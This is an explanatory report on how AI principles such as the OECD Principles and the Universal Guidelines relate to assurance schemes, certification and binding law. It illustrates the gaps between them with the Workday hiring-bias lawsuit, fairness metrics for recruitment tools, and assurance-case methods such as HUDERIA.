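# From AI principles to assurance schemes, and where binding law begins

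## Principles, assurance and binding law: the basic concepts

Principles for artificial intelligence are general statements about how AI systems, and the organisations that build and use them, should behave. Two well-known sets are the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, and the Universal Guidelines for AI, which a coalition of civil society groups called The Public Voice issued in 2018. Neither is legally binding. AI assurance means checking whether a system or an organisation can be trusted, often against principles like these, and reporting the result to others. Binding law imposes duties on people and organisations whether or not they agreed to them. The three cover overlapping subjects, and companies often speak of them together, but a company can do well on one and badly on another.

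### A certificate and a lawsuit

Workday, a US company, sells software that many large employers use to handle job applications. Workday (2025) announced in June that an outside firm, Schellman, had certified it against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Another firm, Coalfire, had attested that Workday's practices were in line with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST.

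Four weeks before that announcement, a federal court in San Francisco had allowed a nationwide age discrimination claim against the company to go forward (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). The lead plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He alleges that companies using Workday's platform rejected him for more than 100 positions, often within minutes of his applying (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

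The certificate does not by itself entitle Mobley to anything. According to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's standard vocabulary, a statement that someone has met a set of requirements "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". Mobley's case rests instead on statutes, including the federal laws against age and disability discrimination, and Californian law. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let the Californian and disability claims proceed. Workday calls the allegations false and says that its tools look only at job qualifications, and no court has yet decided who is right.

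The words "of itself" are needed because a contract or a statute can give a certificate or standard legal effect. A contract can oblige a supplier to hold a certificate, and a statute can reward a company for following a standard, as EU law does through a rule called the presumption of conformity.

### The vocabulary of checking

A principle states an aim but not how to achieve it or how to check whether it has been achieved. For example, one of the UK's five principles is that AI systems should not discriminate unfairly. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) treats principles as the "what" and assurance techniques and technical standards as the "how".

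The same guidance defines assurance as the process of "measuring, evaluating and communicating" the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means gathering data on how a system performs, along with documents about its design and management. Evaluating means assessing that material for risks and impacts, for example against benchmarks in a standard. Communicating can mean anything from an internal dashboard to a public report or a certificate. The term comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) still presents assurance as a way to show that AI systems are trustworthy.

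Assurance differs from legal compliance. Casovan and Güçlütürk's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the EU's AI Act does not define assurance, and distinguishes compliance, which means meeting the applicable rules, from assurance, a wider evaluation meant to build confidence. A company may comply without giving outsiders any evidence of it or, like Workday, hold evidence of good governance while a court considers whether it broke the law.

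An audit is one way of producing assurance. ISO/IEC define it as a process of obtaining information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far requirements set beforehand are met. An audit can cover a product, a process or a whole management system. Some researchers, including Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), use the word more narrowly. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, they describe an audit as focused mainly on a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, and tending to look for faults. Assurance, in their account, also covers how the system is built, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. They count audits as a major element of assurance and acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of what they call assurance. The difference matters when reading a company's claims, because the auditors in an "AI audit" may have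 examined thousands of decisions or only the procedures of the department that oversees them. From here on, this report uses "audit" in ISO/IEC's wider sense and notes what the auditor examined.

Conformity assessment is the broadest of the technical terms. ISO/IEC define it as a demonstration that "specified requirements" are fulfilled, and a specified requirement is simply a need or expectation that someone has stated, in a law, a standard or elsewhere. It can be detailed or general. The assessment can also end in a negative finding. Testing, inspection, audit and certification can all form part of it. What separates its varieties is who does the work:

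- In a first-party assessment, the organisation checks itself or its own product. It remains first-party if the organisation hires a consultant whom it controls.
- In a second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest does the checking, such as a customer or a government purchasing office.
- In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

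Certification is a third party's written statement that the object meets the requirements. When a company makes such a statement about itself, the correct term is "declaration". Accreditation is an authoritative body's statement that a certifier, laboratory or other assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work.

Workday's announcement shows how easily the terms get mixed up, since the company described its certificate and its attestation as "accreditations". In ISO/IEC's terms, Schellman certified Workday, and only an accreditation body could accredit Schellman. The UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, has listed Schellman among the firms in its programme for accrediting ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains that ISO writes standards but certifies nobody. ISO's *How to become a certification body* says that certifiers decide whether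 to seek accreditation, so certificates against the same standard can come from accredited or unaccredited certifiers.

What the certificate covers also matters. Workday describes its ISO credential as concerning its overall AI governance programme, which is different from the ranking an applicant received for a particular job.

### Soft law and binding law

Lawyers use the term soft law for rules that their makers expect others to follow but that create no legal duty. The OECD separates binding from non-binding texts in its classification of legal instruments, printed at the end of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the OECD Principles. Some 460 substantive instruments have come out of its work since 1961, and it sorts them into five categories.

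Decisions of the OECD Council are legally binding on all member countries except those that abstained when the Council adopted them. The Council's Recommendations are not legally binding, but they carry a political commitment, and the governments that adhere to them are expected to do their best to implement them. International agreements bind the countries that are parties to them. Substantive outcome documents, usually produced by a ministerial meeting, tend to set general principles or long-term goals and have what the OECD calls a solemn character. Other arrangements and understandings fall into a residual category.

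The AI text is a Recommendation and remained one after its revisions in 2023 and 2024. In keeping with that status, the Council "recommends" that governments promote and implement the principles and "calls on" AI actors, meaning the organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's life, to do the same. The principles use "should", often with a qualifier such as "appropriate to the context".

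A Decision probably would not have directly helped someone in Mobley's position. Decisions bind member countries, so a government would still have had to turn the commitment into national law before it applied to a software company. A rule can also be binding without anyone having the power to punish a breach. Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023), a policy brief on OECD instruments, notes that the OECD has no sanctions for either type of instrument and relies on peer pressure, by comparing countries' performance and publishing information.

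Soft law can still have influence. Within weeks of the Recommendation's adoption, leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed AI principles drawn from it, and Kim and colleagues take their definition of an AI system from the OECD. Others can use a non-binding text in a standard, a contract or a statute, and its wording may then acquire a force it did not originally have.

### Six steps from principle to consequence

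A principle affects a company or an applicant only after several steps, and something can be lost at each. The table below illustrates these steps with a short case from the UK government's guidance, in which a growing company has built an AI system to sift job candidates and brings in an outside auditor to look for bias. The guidance gives no numerical threshold, so the criterion and verdict in the table are invented.

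| Step | What it is | In the recruitment case |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A general aim | AI systems should not discriminate unfairly |
| Requirement | What a particular party has to achieve | The company must ensure that its sifting tool does not disadvantage any ethnic group |
| Criterion | A statement that an assessor can find met or not met | For each vacancy, every group's pass rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate |
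| Evidence | Material that bears on the criterion | Company data and access to the system, from which the auditor measures outcomes |
| Verdict | The assessor's finding | Not met |
| Consequence | What happens next, and to whom | The auditor recommends changes and helps the developers make them |

ISO/IEC use the single term "specified requirement" for both the second and the third rows. Separating them is useful because the choice of criterion can decide the verdict. For example, the tool might screen applicants for two vacancies, each with 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. It passes 50 applicants from A and 20 from B for one job, and 20 from A and 50 from B for the other. In each vacancy, the less successful group passes at 40% of the other's rate, far below the 80% threshold. Across both vacancies, however, each group has 70 passes out of 200, so an auditor who applied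 the threshold to the total would find the criterion met, even though the tool, data and principle are unchanged.

Sellers reports Stanford University research that found a hiring tool can pass a bias audit in the aggregate and still systematically screen out certain groups of applicants.

The available evidence limits what an auditor can detect. In the UK case, the auditor found that the model was more likely to pass candidates who lived in a certain area, and home addresses may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability. An auditor without address data would probably have missed the pattern.

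The consequences in this case involve only the auditor and the company. The developers get advice and the tool presumably improves, but the guidance describes no remedy for the candidates it had already rejected. Elsewhere, the same document lists redress for affected individuals, such as an appeals process, among the measures organisations can adopt. Certification can have a more serious consequence, since the certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate when the company no longer meets the requirements, but that too penalises the company without helping the rejected candidates.

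### Five questions about enforceability

Whether a duty is enforceable depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who must act?
2. What exactly must they do?
3. Is the duty in force?
4. Who can check, and punish a breach?
5. What can a harmed person obtain?

To be enforceable, an obligation must bind an identified party, be definite enough for someone to judge whether it has been met, be legally in force, and be backed by a court or authority that can impose a consequence. A remedy is what the harmed person obtains, and it is separate from enforceability. For example, a regulator may fine a company heavily while the people the company harmed receive nothing.

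The Workday litigation shows that the answers can be hard to establish even where the law is old and plainly binding. The central dispute is over who must act. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises court filings of 10 November 2026 in which the company calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions in question and says that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. Judge Lin had held in June that Workday could be liable under Californian law, even for screening people outside the state, because it allegedly took part in unlawful conduct from its headquarters there. That ruling let the claims continue without establishing that the conduct took place.

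It is also unclear exactly what the duty requires. Federal law forbids disability discrimination, but the plaintiffs have to persuade a court that a tool breaches that ban if it screens people out over "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history. There is less doubt that the duty is in force, because the discrimination statutes already apply without a new law about AI. Timing can be decisive with newer legislation, since a legislature may adopt a duty years before it takes effect, or postpone it, as the EU has done with its rules for high-risk AI systems.

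A court can impose consequences and order the parties to hand over evidence, but that has not settled the facts here. Workday says that the data it disclosed contains no ages, that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age, and that for the overwhelming majority of the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them. These are one side's arguments, but they show how much a legal claim may depend on the records that an assurance process would also need.

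So far, Mobley and the other applicants have obtained only a chance to be heard. On 9 March 2027 the judge will consider whether they can proceed as a group. Most people in their position never get that far. Insurance Journal reports little litigation over employers' use of these tools. Experts attribute this partly to the complexity of such lawsuits and partly to many applicants not knowing when an employer has used AI software on them.

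## What the OECD Principles and the Universal Guidelines demand

If the Universal Guidelines were law, a job applicant rejected by software would have the right to know the basis of the decision and the right to have a person make the final decision. The OECD Principles address the same issues but give the applicant neither right. Under them, companies should provide an explanation "where feasible and useful" and safeguards such as human oversight. The two texts appeared seven months apart, and much of the difference between them comes from who wrote them and whose agreement the writers needed.

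### How each text arose

The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has a short preamble and twelve rules, each one or two sentences long. The coalition released it in Brussels on 23 October 2018, to coincide with an international conference of data protection regulators. More than 150 experts and 40 organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, had already endorsed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Public Voice* (2018), a notice from the US privacy group EPIC. By May 2019, more than 250 experts and 60 organisations had done so, according to Blinken Open Society Archives' *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*.

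Most signatories listed in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) are consumer, privacy and scientific groups, but the list also includes some companies, such as the staffing firm Adecco, and Mexico's education ministry. One organisation, from Fiji, is listed as a random string of letters and digits, so nobody seems to have vetted the entries closely. The Center reopened the Guidelines for endorsement on their fifth anniversary in 2023.

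The OECD was already working on its own text. In May 2018 it had decided to convene a group of experts, and more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. EPIC (2018) reported that its president, Marc Rotenberg, urged OECD member countries in November 2018 to endorse the Guidelines. The OECD Council instead adopted the organisation's own principles on 22 May 2019. AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) reported that the initial supporters were the 36 countries that were then members and six others.

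The number of adherents has grown slowly since. By December 2023 there were 46, made up of the OECD's 38 members and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The EU became the 47th in May 2024. The OECD's online overview still gives the total as 47, but Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025 as one of ten adherents from outside the organisation, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). The eight non-member countries above, the EU and Saudi Arabia account for those ten, so the current total is most likely 48.

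### What the OECD changed in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 the OECD Council updated only the definition of an AI system, mainly to make clear that it covers generative AI. In May 2024 the Council revised the principles themselves. It added passages on misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and called for ways to override or shut down a system that behaves badly. It also moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle. In a report to ministers on implementation, the OECD (2024) explained that these two apply to all the principles, not only to safety.

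The revision both widened and weakened the passage on explanations. Under the 2019 text, people adversely affected by a system should be able to challenge its outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. Under the current text, everyone affected should receive such information, which can also cover the sources of the data, but only "where feasible and useful". Under a separate clause, adversely affected people should still receive information that lets them challenge the output. That condition doesn't apply here, but the information no longer has to be plain or to cover the factors and logic. The OECD's report presented the changes to this principle as clarifications.

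### The twelve Guidelines beside the OECD text

The table pairs each Guideline with the closest passage in the current OECD text, cited by principle number. Principle 1.2 covers human rights and fairness, 1.3 transparency, 1.4 safety and 1.5 accountability.

| Universal Guideline | What it demands | Nearest OECD wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Transparency | People have a right to know the basis of an AI decision about them, including its factors, logic and techniques | Plain information on data sources, factors, processes "and/or" logic, "where feasible and useful" (1.3) |
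| Right to Human Determination | People have a right to a final decision by a person | Safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight" (1.2) |
| Identification | The public must know which institution is responsible for a system | None; people should know that they are interacting with AI (1.3), but not whose it is |
| Fairness | Institutions must ensure that systems show no unfair bias and make no impermissible discriminatory decisions | AI actors should respect non-discrimination, equality and fairness (1.2) and manage the risk of harmful bias (1.5) |
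| Assessment and Accountability | Deployment only after an adequate evaluation of purpose, benefits and risks; institutions must answer for decisions | Risk management in each phase, and accountability that depends on role and context (1.5); no condition on deployment |
| Accuracy, Reliability and Validity | Institutions must ensure all three in decisions | Systems should be robust and "function appropriately" (1.4); no mention of accuracy |
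| Data Quality | Institutions must establish where data came from and assure its quality and relevance | Traceability of datasets (1.5); no quality requirement |
| Public Safety | Institutions must assess the risks of systems that control physical devices, and put safety controls in place | No system should pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks (1.4) |
| Cybersecurity | Institutions must secure systems against threats | Systems should be secure throughout their life (1.4) |
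| Prohibition on Secret Profiling | No institution may run a secret profiling system | None |
| Prohibition on Unitary Scoring | No national government may keep a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents | None |
| Termination | An institution must terminate a system that people can no longer control | Mechanisms, "as appropriate", for overriding, repairing or decommissioning a system "as needed" (1.4) |

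The missing identification duty matters in recruitment, where applicants deal with an employer and may never learn whose software sorted them. The Guideline would let them find out, but it would not settle a dispute like Workday's over who was responsible for the rejections.

### Verbs and qualifiers

The OECD Principles use "should" for every demand. The Universal Guidelines use it only once, in the rule on evaluation before deployment. Seven of the twelve Guidelines contain "must", the two prohibitions use "shall", the first two Guidelines grant a "right", and the last imposes an "affirmative obligation".

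The Guidelines are not binding, despite their stronger verbs. In the preamble, The Public Voice asks others to put the rules into ethical standards, national law and international agreements, and it wants those laws to use the word "must".

Even if a parliament copied the OECD principles into a statute and changed every "should" to "must", qualifiers such as "where feasible and useful" would still weaken them. A company with a complex model could argue that it cannot explain a decision, or that an explanation would not be useful, and the text does not specify who has to find it useful. The "and/or" in the same clause may also let the company disclose the factors behind a decision but leave out the logic.

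Other qualifiers can either tighten or loosen a requirement. "Consistent with the state of the art", which appears four times with slight variations, raises the standard as technology improves, but excuses a company from anything that nobody can yet do. "Appropriate to the context" allows stricter requirements for a rejected job application than for a film recommendation, but also lets a company argue that its own context calls for little.

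The Guidelines are also open-ended, since someone must decide what counts as an "adequate" evaluation or "unfair" bias. In an explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice accepts that there is "no simple answer" to what is unfair. The memorandum also includes some qualifications that the rules lack. Under it, institutions should take safety precautions "as appropriate", and an explanation of each decision must be possible, though the person concerned may not be able to interpret it.

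### A final decision by a person

Suppose an employer's software rejects 500 applications overnight, and a recruiter can reopen any of them but never does. The employer has not met the Guideline, because no person has made a final determination. Under the OECD wording, the employer has a good defence, because a "capacity" for human oversight exists whether or not anyone uses it. The words "such as" before that phrase also make oversight only one example of a safeguard the employer might choose.

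The OECD's original wording was closer to the Guidelines. Its example of a safeguard in 2019 was "capacity for human determination", which the 2024 revision replaced with "human agency and oversight". The OECD report's discussion of this principle gives reasons for adding safeguards against misuse but none for dropping "determination". Oversight is broader because it can include monitoring a system across thousands of decisions, but it does not require a person to make any particular decision.

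The Public Voice's memorandum makes an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, which cannot wait for someone to approve each manoeuvre. In such cases, the rule requires only that a person assess the outcome when the system fails. This exception would not help the employer, who could easily have a recruiter decide before the rejections go out. However, the employer might benefit from the Guideline's failure to specify how much attention the person must give to each case, since a recruiter who approves all 500 rejections with one click has arguably made 500 final determinations.

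### Switching a system off

Under the Termination Obligation, an institution must end the use of a system once "human control of the system is no longer possible". The memorandum calls this the "ultimate statement of accountability". The OECD had no comparable passage until 2024, when it added one in light of discussions about people losing control of AI, including at the UK's AI Safety Summit the previous November. The new clause calls for mechanisms for people to override, repair or decommission a system, but it does not specify who should decide when they are needed or oblige anyone to use them.

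The OECD clause has a broader trigger than the Guideline's termination duty. It applies when a system risks "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour", whereas the duty applies only when an institution loses control of a system. The duty would not cover a recruitment tool that screens out older applicants but remains fully under its operator's control. An institution that has lost control of a system may be unable to shut it down unless it built in a way to do so beforehand. The OECD clause covers this preparation, but the Guideline does not mention it.

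### The two bans

The OECD Principles concern how people develop and use AI, and they rule out no particular use. The Guidelines rule out two.

The Public Voice derives the ban on secret profiling from the identification duty, because people cannot hold an institution to account for a profile they do not know about. The nearest OECD passages, on privacy and on making people aware of their interactions with AI, may not cover the typical case, in which an institution builds a profile from data about a person who has not interacted with any system. But the Guidelines do not define a "secret profiling system" or list any exceptions, so the ban, read literally, could reach a bank's confidential fraud checks or a police investigation.

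The ban on unitary scoring is narrower, covering only a single number that a national government gives each person and uses for many purposes. The Public Voice objects that such a score fixes a person's treatment in several areas of life at once. It accepts that companies might create similar scores, but argues that competition and regulation could restrain them, while nothing could counterbalance a government's score. Read literally, the ban does not cover city or regional authorities either.

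An opponent of a government score could still invoke the OECD's references to dignity, privacy and equality. The government could reply that its scheme respects all three, and the outcome would depend on the scheme's details. Under a ban on general-purpose scores, the opponent would only have to show that the score exists and is general-purpose. The EU's AI Act later prohibited some forms of social scoring.

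### When an assessment should stop a project

The Universal Guidelines' rule on assessment allows deployment only after an adequate evaluation, but it doesn't specify what follows from a bad result. According to the memorandum, a central purpose of the evaluation is to decide whether the system should exist at all, and if it reveals substantial risks, "then the project should not move forward". The OECD, by contrast, asks AI actors to manage risks systematically and to "address" them. A company that found a serious bias in its recruitment tool could therefore keep using it while adjusting the model and monitoring the results.

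The memorandum does not make clear whether "substantial" refers to the risks before or after the institution has taken precautions. If it means the risks before precautions, the rule would stop surgical robots and most self-driving cars. But the Public Safety Obligation requires institutions to assess the risks of such systems and then "implement safety controls", which would be pointless if every risky project had to end. The more plausible reading is that a project should stop if substantial risks remain after the controls. The stopping rule appears only in the memorandum, and only as a "should", so anyone who adopts just the twelve Guidelines leaves it out.

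### What only the OECD text has

The OECD asks for risk management throughout a system's life, from planning and data collection through testing and operation to retirement. The Guidelines concentrate on deployment, although the memorandum extends the assessment to the period of use. The OECD's traceability clause is also broader than the duty to know where data came from. It covers datasets, processes and decisions, so that people can analyse a system's outputs and answer inquiries about them. The parties to the Workday case are arguing over records of this kind.

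Labour is prominent in the OECD Principles, which say AI actors should respect internationally recognised labour rights, tell people about AI in the workplace and treat threats to labour rights as a risk to manage. The Universal Guidelines' preamble mentions employment among the areas where automated analysis has serious consequences, but none of the twelve rules is specific to workers or covers intellectual property, misinformation or the environment. Since 2024 the OECD has also asked companies to work with their suppliers and users on risks, where appropriate, as part of responsible business conduct.

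The OECD also makes five recommendations to governments. They should support research, build up data and computing infrastructure, let developers test systems in controlled settings, help workers whom AI displaces, and promote international technical standards. Most of this supports the industry and its workforce. The OECD also wants governments to review their regulations, but the stated aim is "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI", and none of the five recommendations calls for a regulator or a right of complaint. The Guidelines single out national governments in only one rule, the scoring ban.

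The OECD Recommendation also defines an AI system, whereas the Public Voice declined to draw a boundary beyond assuming some degree of automated decision-making. A legislature has to draw one, and both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI adopted the OECD's revised definition. That definition is the part of the Recommendation with the clearest effect on binding law, although it does not say what anyone should do.

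### The argument over flexible wording

*Evolving with innovation*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that governments with different legal systems and resources can adapt the principles "at a manageable pace" because they are non-binding, and that their flexible wording can keep up with the technology.

The record of adoption supports the first point. Countries that would struggle to agree on a treaty have adopted the OECD text, while the Guidelines have no comparable list of government supporters. Joining can also be quick. According to the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the European Commission submitted its plan to join on 19 April 2024, and within four days national delegations had examined the text and raised no reservations.

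The effects of adoption are less clear. The OECD's 2024 report found that 41 adherents had a national AI strategy, up from only a few countries in 2017, and that the UK's and Israel's own principles reflect the OECD's. It also counted some 850 policy initiatives. But governments reported these themselves, and the examples range from legislation to Portugal's use of AI against illegal fishing. Some are older than the principles they supposedly implement, including a 2016 French law on algorithms in government and the EU's data protection regulation. Wide adherence may also mean that joining requires little of a government. For example, Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, has joined a text that calls for respect for democratic values.

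The evidence on how well the two texts have lasted is mixed. In 2024 the OECD judged its text "fit for purpose overall", despite the arrival of generative AI. But it had to add a clause on overriding and decommissioning systems, while the far less flexible Guidelines had contained a termination duty since 2018. The Guidelines have also dated in places, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which promotes them, named sustainability and gender equity as issues that had emerged since they were written. The OECD text has probably lasted partly because of its review procedure, which requires a committee to report on it within five years of the latest revision and at least every ten years after that. A stricter text could be reviewed the same way.

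The main objection to the qualifiers is that they let companies judge their own compliance. Two employers might use the same recruitment tool, but one gives each rejected applicant the reasons while the other decides that this is not feasible. Both can say that they follow the OECD Principles, and an outsider would find it hard to prove either wrong.

Firm wording has not clearly done better in practice. The Center maintains that many of the Guidelines' principles have entered national law and international frameworks since 2018. That may be true, but the Guidelines drew on existing data protection law, so later statutes may owe more to that law than to the Guidelines. *Bridging the intention-action gap in the Universal Guidelines on AI* (2023) praises the Guidelines as comprehensive in their intentions, but its title refers to a gap between those intentions and action.

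The OECD's defence also conflates two kinds of discretion. Because the text is non-binding, each government can already decide how far and how fast to act. The qualifiers give companies discretion too, and differences between countries do not justify that. A better justification is that the same five principles have to cover film recommendations and job applications, and no single rule on explanations would suit both. This supports setting a separate rule for each use, but the OECD text does not specify who should write them.

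## How a principle becomes a criterion that can be checked

Anyone turning "AI systems should not discriminate unfairly" into a rule for recruitment software has to make five choices that the principle leaves open: an interpretation of fairness, a property the software must have, a measure of that property, a threshold, and the evidence an assessor will accept.

### One tool, two verdicts

Suppose a tool screens 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. It selects 50 from A and 38 from B, and everyone it selects is qualified for the job.

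| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 45 |
| Selected, all of them qualified | 50 | 38 |
| Selected, as a share of all applicants | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Selected, as a share of qualified applicants | 0.83 | 0.84 |

One assessor takes fairness to mean that each group should succeed at a similar rate, and so measures the selection ratio, which is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. The tool fails because this is below the 80%, or four-fifths, threshold from the earlier recruitment example, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for spotting possible discrimination in hiring.

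Another assessor takes fairness to mean that qualified people should have the same chance of selection whatever their group, which researchers call equal opportunity. This assessor compares the groups' true positive rates. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, defines the true positive rate as the proportion of positive cases that a system correctly predicts. In recruitment, that is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects. The two groups' rates are 0.83 and 0.84, so the tool passes.

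Better engineering would not remove the conflict. When a tool selects only qualified people, a group's selection rate equals the share of the group that is qualified multiplied by the share of those people whom the tool selects. The ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is therefore (0.45 / 0.60) × (0.844 / 0.833), or 0.75 × 1.013, which gives 0.76. If the tool selected the same share of qualified people from both groups, the ratio would be 0.75 and the tool would fail the four-fifths test. To reach 0.80, it would have to select 40 people from group B instead of 38, which would be 89% of the qualified people in B, compared with 83% in A. The tool would then pass an equal-opportunity test that allows a gap of ten percentage points but fail one that allows only five.

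Which interpretation is better depends largely on why 60 people in one group count as qualified and only 45 in the other. If "qualified" means having a degree that the job doesn't need, or resembling past employees whom biased managers rated highly, the equal-opportunity test relies on an unfair standard. The selection ratio would at least reveal the disparity. If the label is sound, judging the tool by the ratio faults it for a difference that arose before anyone applied.

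The selection ratio is also easier to calculate, because an employer needs only a list of applicants, their groups and the results. To calculate the true positive rate, the employer must know how many of the people it rejected were qualified, which employers seldom find out. New York City's law on bias audits uses a selection ratio but sets no pass mark.

The verdict can also depend on what evidence the assessor requires. If the tool's underlying selection rate were the same for both groups, chance would produce a gap of 12 people or more about one time in ten. An assessor who required a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level would therefore not fail the tool on these 200 applicants, but would fail it on 2,000 applicants with the same observed rates.

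### What an assessor can accept as evidence

Even an agreed measure may be unreliable. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, found that configurations of the same model with similar accuracy gave different labels to about a quarter of the questions. Two settings of a recruitment tool could therefore look equally good in an assessor's report but reject different applicants. The paper also found that leaving out disputed questions raised the reported accuracy. A usable criterion must therefore specify the configuration, the number of runs, and which cases the tester may exclude.

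Evidence also goes out of date. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) trace a path from a regulation to a claim, then through risks and policies to a control, the evidence that the control works, and an audit. If the control fails, so does the claim that depends on it. They compared thirteen audit and assurance frameworks and found that they centre on documents and fall short of continuous monitoring. They regard this approach as unworkable for AI agents that act and change faster than auditors can review them. Their alternative converts the output of monitoring tools into a running series of passes and failures. It reached the level they call "posture-ready", but on a benchmark they designed themselves. Continuous testing would catch a tool that passes in January and drifts below 0.80 in March, but someone would still have to justify setting the threshold at 0.80.

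Some principles attract far more of this work than others. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, examined the 938 tools that the OECD had catalogued by July 2025 for putting trustworthy AI into practice. Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness, while few tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. They suggest that developers build tools for what is easiest or most in demand. The counts rely on the OECD's labels, and a tool labelled "fairness" may calculate only one of the two measures above. Still, a company that starts from the available tools will probably have criteria for bias but none for energy use.

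### Assurance cases: showing the reasoning

One way to expose these choices is to write them down as an argument. *Argument-based assurance cases*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), defines an assurance case as a set of structured claims, arguments and evidence that gives confidence that an AI system will have particular qualities. The method comes from safety engineering, where engineers use it to argue, for example, that an aircraft will be acceptably safe in its intended use. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to arguing that a system will be ethically acceptable.

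The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, received a detailed proposal of this kind in September 2021, while one of its committees was preparing a legal framework for AI. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) sets out four connected processes. A project team would first answer a questionnaire about the system and its context, which would automatically generate a report on the risks to address. The team would also involve the people the system might affect and work with them to assess its impact on their rights. Finally, it would build an assurance case.

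Building the case takes three steps, which the team repeats as the project develops. It sets goals and works out which properties the system or project needs in order to meet them. It acts to give the system those properties. It then compiles evidence of what it did, so that it can support specific claims. For the recruitment tool, an invented case might run as follows:

- Goal: the tool is fair to applicants from every ethnic group.
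- Property: qualified applicants have the same chance of selection whatever their group.
- Claim: on last year's applications, the share of qualified applicants selected differed between groups by no more than five percentage points.
- Evidence: the test results, the method for deciding who was qualified, and a record of later changes to the model.

A critic can now see where to object. Someone who believes fairness requires similar selection rates can challenge the property, and someone who distrusts the "qualified" label can challenge the evidence. A certificate alone would not show either of them what to challenge. But the team chooses its own claims, and this one suits a tool that fails the four-fifths test.

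It is also unclear when an assurance case is good enough to accept. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on discussions with stakeholders about certifying autonomous machinery this way. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same result on the same case, but the paper found no objective criteria for accepting one. An existing framework for vehicle safety cases defined how to assess a case but not when to accept it. Auditors would also need expertise in both safety and data science, and suppliers might want to keep the inner parts of the argument confidential to protect their intellectual property.

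Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York have since made the arguments easier to construct with the *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, an open-source tool for setting them out as diagrams. A clear diagram helps a reader find the weak point in an argument, but the reader still has to decide whether the weakness is serious enough to reject the argument.

### What became of the proposal: HUDERIA

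In November 2024, the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted a methodology for human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment (HUDERIA), according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact*. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) records that government representatives approved the methodology on 26 February 2025 and the first part of an accompanying model, with practical resources, on 25 February 2026.

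HUDERIA has four elements:

1. A context-based risk analysis, known as COBRA, in which users collect information about a system's context, design and deployment in order to identify risks and decide how much further work they require.
2. A stakeholder engagement process, which brings in the people whom the system may affect.
3. A risk and impact assessment, which uses human rights concepts such as the scale, scope and probability of harm.
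4. A mitigation plan, which sets out how to prevent, reduce or remedy the harm.

Users then repeat the assessment as the technology or the circumstances change.

Most of this follows the 2021 proposal. The opening risk analysis and the stakeholder process remain, and the mitigation plan, once part of the impact assessment, is now a separate element. The assurance case is gone, so a team that follows HUDERIA produces an assessment and a plan but doesn't have to set out an argument, claim by claim, that an outsider could accept or reject.

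The method also does not set a threshold. Agence Europe gives the example of a recruitment system found to be biased against certain demographic groups, which a team might mitigate by adjusting the algorithm or adding human controls. The team must decide whether 0.76 counts as bias and, after mitigation, whether 0.81 is good enough.

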